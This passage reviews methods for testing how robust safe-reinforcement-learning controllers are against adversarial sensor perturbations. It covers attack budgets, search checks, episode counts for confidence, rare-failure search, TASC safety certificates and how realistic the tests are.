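When the measured cost falls as the attack budget grows, a tester can correct for this by carrying forward the highest cost found at a smaller budget. On Drone-Circle, where early endings lowered the total cost at larger budgets, the attack of Fan and colleagues produced a mean cost of 54.82 at ε = 0.05 and 43.2 at ε = 0.10. An attacker with the larger budget could have used the smaller perturbations, so the worst-case cost at ε = 0.10 is also at least about 54.82.

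Choosing the highest of several noisy results biases the estimate upward. If ten attacks all have a true mean cost of 20 and each measurement has a standard error of 3, the highest measured mean will typically be between 24 and 25. The tester should therefore rerun the winning attack on new episodes and report the second result.

An attacker with full access can always run a black-box attack, so the worst case with full access is at least as bad as the worst case without it. Yet Fan and colleagues' black-box attack sometimes beat both full-access attacks, MC and MR. Carlini and colleagues regard such a result as strong evidence of gradient masking, in which the victim's gradients mislead the search. In safe RL, it may also mean that the critic was inaccurate or that its estimates covered too short a horizon.

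### Testing the search itself

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the number of search steps does not make the attack more successful. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened their searches, the mean cost rose by 5% to 14% across both versions of MinMax and two teams. These increases were well within the variation between episodes or runs.

Repeating a test can change the result by more than that. The mean cost for MinMax-R against the WCMASAC team is 21.5 in the paper's main results and 15.1 in its test of search length, although the settings appear to be the same. This is a reason to repeat whole tests as well as lengthen the search.

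A search that has stopped improving may have found only a local maximum. Suppose that lowering a position reading by 0.05 raises the predicted cost from 1 to 2, while raising the reading by 0.05 increases the cost to 9 after a slight dip. A gradient search that starts from the true reading will lower the reading and stop at a cost of 2, however many steps it takes. A search from a random starting point may find the cost of 9. Fan et al. and Zhu et al. both start their searches from the true observation, so random restarts would be a simple addition.

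Restarts do not help if the search maximises the wrong quantity. MR sometimes causes more violations than MC, so a tester needs several substantially different objectives. Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little. MC, MR and mixtures of the two all rely on the same short-sighted critics, so the tester should also include an adversary trained over whole episodes.

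A test can also understate what an attacker could do if it averages each attack's results separately. Suppose attack A causes a cost of 100 from one starting position and zero from another, while attack B does the reverse. Each has a mean cost of 50, but an attacker who chose between them after seeing the starting position would cause a cost of 100 every time. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the strongest attack for each example rather than the strongest on average. In a simulator with random events, the tester must choose the attack for each starting position using one set of runs and measure its cost on another, or luck will inflate the result.

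Another of their checks is to attack a model that the tester has deliberately broken. For safe RL, the tester could alter a controller so that it steers out of its strip whenever the position reading is between 0.04 and 0.05 too high. If an attack with ε = 0.05 does not find this fault, its failure against the original controller is weak evidence that the original is robust. A gradient search might well miss the fault, because it has no effect on the steering until the error reaches 0.04.

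Carlini and colleagues also advise raising the budget until the attack always succeeds. This check is harder to interpret in safe RL. If a car's controller never commands a dangerous speed, whatever it observes, no budget will make the car speed. An attack may therefore fail at a huge budget because the design is safe, and the tester has to examine the controller to find out. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist.

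### How many episodes a test needs

Even for one fixed attack, a test without violations leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If a share p of episodes contains a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 episodes, p is 5.8%. The last column of the table shows the mean cost if each of these undetected failures lasted a full 300-step episode.

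| Episodes without a violation | Highest compatible failure rate | Highest compatible mean cost |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% | 41.7 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 17.4 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

Fifty episodes without a violation are not enough to show that the mean cost is below 5. Without further assumptions about how long a failure can last, the tester would need 179 such episodes. Fan and colleagues used 50 episodes for each defended controller, including a regularised drone controller with a mean cost of 0.0.

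The calculation treats the episodes as independent trials of one controller. More episodes on that controller provide no information about what another training run would produce. If five training runs all produce safe controllers, as many as 45% of runs could still produce unsafe ones.

### Searching for rare failures

Random tests become impractical when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is safe enough. For 95% confidence, the formula above gives about 300 million miles without an accident.

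Uesato and colleagues looked for conditions that make failure more likely. They did not falsify any observations. Their tester chose only the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for a simulated car and the initial pose for a simulated humanoid that had to remain standing. The search has three steps:

1. **Record failures during training.** An agent fails much more often early in training, so its training history contains many examples.
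2. **Train a predictor.** A neural network learns to estimate the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training.
3. **Choose the tests.** The tester draws many possible starting conditions, runs the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

For the median humanoid agent, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to find one fall, while the predictor needed 33. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used. In the driving task, random testing needed a median of 1,000 episodes and the predictor needed 5.

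The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails in normal use. The tester runs extra episodes from dangerous starts, then gives each failure less weight because those starts are overrepresented. Suppose that 1% of starts are dangerous, that the agent fails in 1% of episodes from those starts, and that it never fails otherwise. The true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, so a thousand random episodes would contain 0.1 failures on average. If half of the thousand episodes begin from dangerous starts instead, the tester can expect five failures. Dangerous starts are now 50 times as common as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/50, and the estimate is (5/50)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

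With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. If training removed the old faults but introduced a new one, the predictor may direct tests away from the new fault, and the estimate will often be too low.

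Since then, researchers have also trained adversaries to choose false observations at every step, as in the collision attack on a turning car. Testers usually draw the starting conditions for these attacks at random. They could combine the two methods by using a failure predictor to choose the starting conditions and then attacking the observations.

### Certificates that bound the worst case from above

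A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a budget can cause a violation under stated conditions. It gives a lower bound on ε*, the largest budget at which the victim stays safe, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, if a certificate covers a budget of 0.01 and an attack succeeds at 0.03, ε* is at least 0.01 and less than 0.03.

In principle, the Lipschitz bounds of Liu and colleagues also put an upper limit on the worst case, but they are usually too loose to rule anything out. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) instead trace the actions that an attacker could cause in a particular situation. They point out that earlier certificates for reinforcement learning guaranteed only a minimum reward or an unchanged policy, not safety.

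Their controller consists of two neural networks. The first estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from an image, and the second gives each possible driving action a score. The controller then takes the action with the highest score. The certification method, called TASC, works as follows:

1. **Bound the estimated positions.** For a budget ε, the method calculates a range that contains every position estimate an attacker could cause.
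2. **Bound the scores.** It calculates the lowest and highest score of each action over that range.
3. **Rule out actions.** Suppose that keeping speed scores between 5 and 7, changing lane between 4 and 6, and braking between 3 and 4.5. Braking can never win, because its highest score is below the lowest score for keeping speed. An attacker might cause either of the other two.
4. **Follow the rest.** The simulator carries out each remaining action, and the method repeats the calculation from each resulting state.
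5. **Check every branch.** If none reaches an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps, the budget is certified, and the method tries a larger one.

With five actions available at each step, the full search tree could contain about 30 billion action sequences after 15 steps. But a small perturbation usually leaves only one or two possible actions, so TASC explored less than 0.001% of the full tree at 15 steps. Wu and colleagues capped the search at 500 states, and it reached this cap in only a few cases.

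The proof depends on strong assumptions. The starting state must be known and the environment must be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The tester needs a simulator that can predict the result of any action and recognise an unsafe state. The training method also needs the true positions of the other vehicles, although the finished controller does not.

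The tested systems were small. Wu and colleagues used three simulated road scenarios, one of which had five other vehicles. The second network received the positions of only the two nearest vehicles. The researchers certified safety over 5, 10 and 15 steps, while a Car-Circle episode lasts 300. These tests date from 2022, so they do not show the current limits of certification.

The method does not apply directly to most controllers attacked in safe RL research. Policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian usually draw steering angles and speeds from a continuous distribution, which would give the tree infinitely many branches. The certificate also requires that the car never enter an unsafe state, whereas a CMDP allows an average cost up to a set limit. For a deterministic controller with a small set of actions, a tester could instead add up the cost along each branch. The highest total would be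 an upper bound on the worst-case cost for that start and number of steps.

A controller that fails to get a certificate may still be safe, because the calculated ranges may include position estimates and actions that no real perturbation could produce. Neither the undefended controllers nor those with standard adversarial training received useful certificates. A training method that also made the position estimates less sensitive to perturbations gave the best overall balance of reward and certified safety. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that the best uncertified defences for image classifiers often appeared far more robust than certified ones, although nobody had proved it.

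They also point out that such proofs cover only specific examples. A certificate for one arrangement of vehicles does not apply to another, so a tester who certifies 50 starting positions still has the sampling problem described above.

### How realistic the tests are

Most observation attacks can change every number the controller receives at every step, but a real intruder might control only one sensor. The false readings may also be physically inconsistent. If a robot receives ten position readings per second, an error that jumps from +0.1 metres to −0.1 metres between consecutive readings looks like a movement of 2 metres per second. The usual attack budget allows such contradictions, although a simple check against the speed sensor might detect them.

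In other respects, the budget is too strict. A blocked camera, a frozen reading or a position that is wrong by a metre would exceed most of the budgets in these tests. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that norm limits do not match real threats well, but argue that a system that fails within such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. This is plausible if the real attacker has at least as much freedom as the simulated one, but less convincing if the test changes 130 inputs at once and the real attacker can change only one.

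An attack's success is easier to judge in simulation than in research on images. Uesato and colleagues point out that when a tester alters an image without a norm limit, a person may have to decide what the correct answer now is, whereas a simulator records whether the robot fell or crashed. Researchers could therefore test frozen sensors, large offsets and other realistic faults and still measure the harm clearly.

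Current measures are often crude. Most count the steps that violate a constraint but ignore how severe each violation is, and in the hand task of Zhu and colleagues, dropping an object adds nothing to the cost. The cost in their road-junction task does reflect severity. It rises as the predicted time to a collision between nearby vehicles gets shorter, so a near miss counts for more than a mild conflict.

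The results also come from few controllers. In their main experiment, Fan and colleagues used one controller per task, and they took the four for the Bullet tasks from those released by Liu's group. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separately trained controllers. There is even less physical evidence, because Fan and colleagues' trial involved one small robot on one indoor track.

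### Audits and forecasts

Defenders of worst-case tests reply that these are audits, meant to find weaknesses rather than predict how often those weaknesses will cause harm. Zhu and colleagues justify their attacker's full access by arguing that it can expose faults weaker tests would miss. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the system works, since a design is hard to keep secret. A controller that withstands every attacker with full access also withstands those who know less, but the reverse is not true.

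This is a good answer to the complaint that few real attackers have a copy of the victim's network, but it does not justify every choice of budget, because an audit needs a defined scope. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between breaking a defence within the limits its designers set and showing that it fails outside them. If Liu's group used a budget of 0.05 to train its cars adversarially, Fan and colleagues' results at 0.10 show only that the protection may not extend to larger errors. That is useful to know, but it does not contradict a claim about errors of up to 0.05.

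A forecast also requires the probability of each kind of error. Suppose an attack adds 99 to the cost of an episode but occurs in one episode in 10,000, while ordinary sensor noise adds 5 to every episode. The attack then raises the average cost by about 0.01, and the noise raises it by 5. Uesato and colleagues could estimate a failure rate because their starting conditions came from a known distribution. Deliberate attacks have no fixed distribution, since an intruder who learns of a weakness may use it as often as possible.
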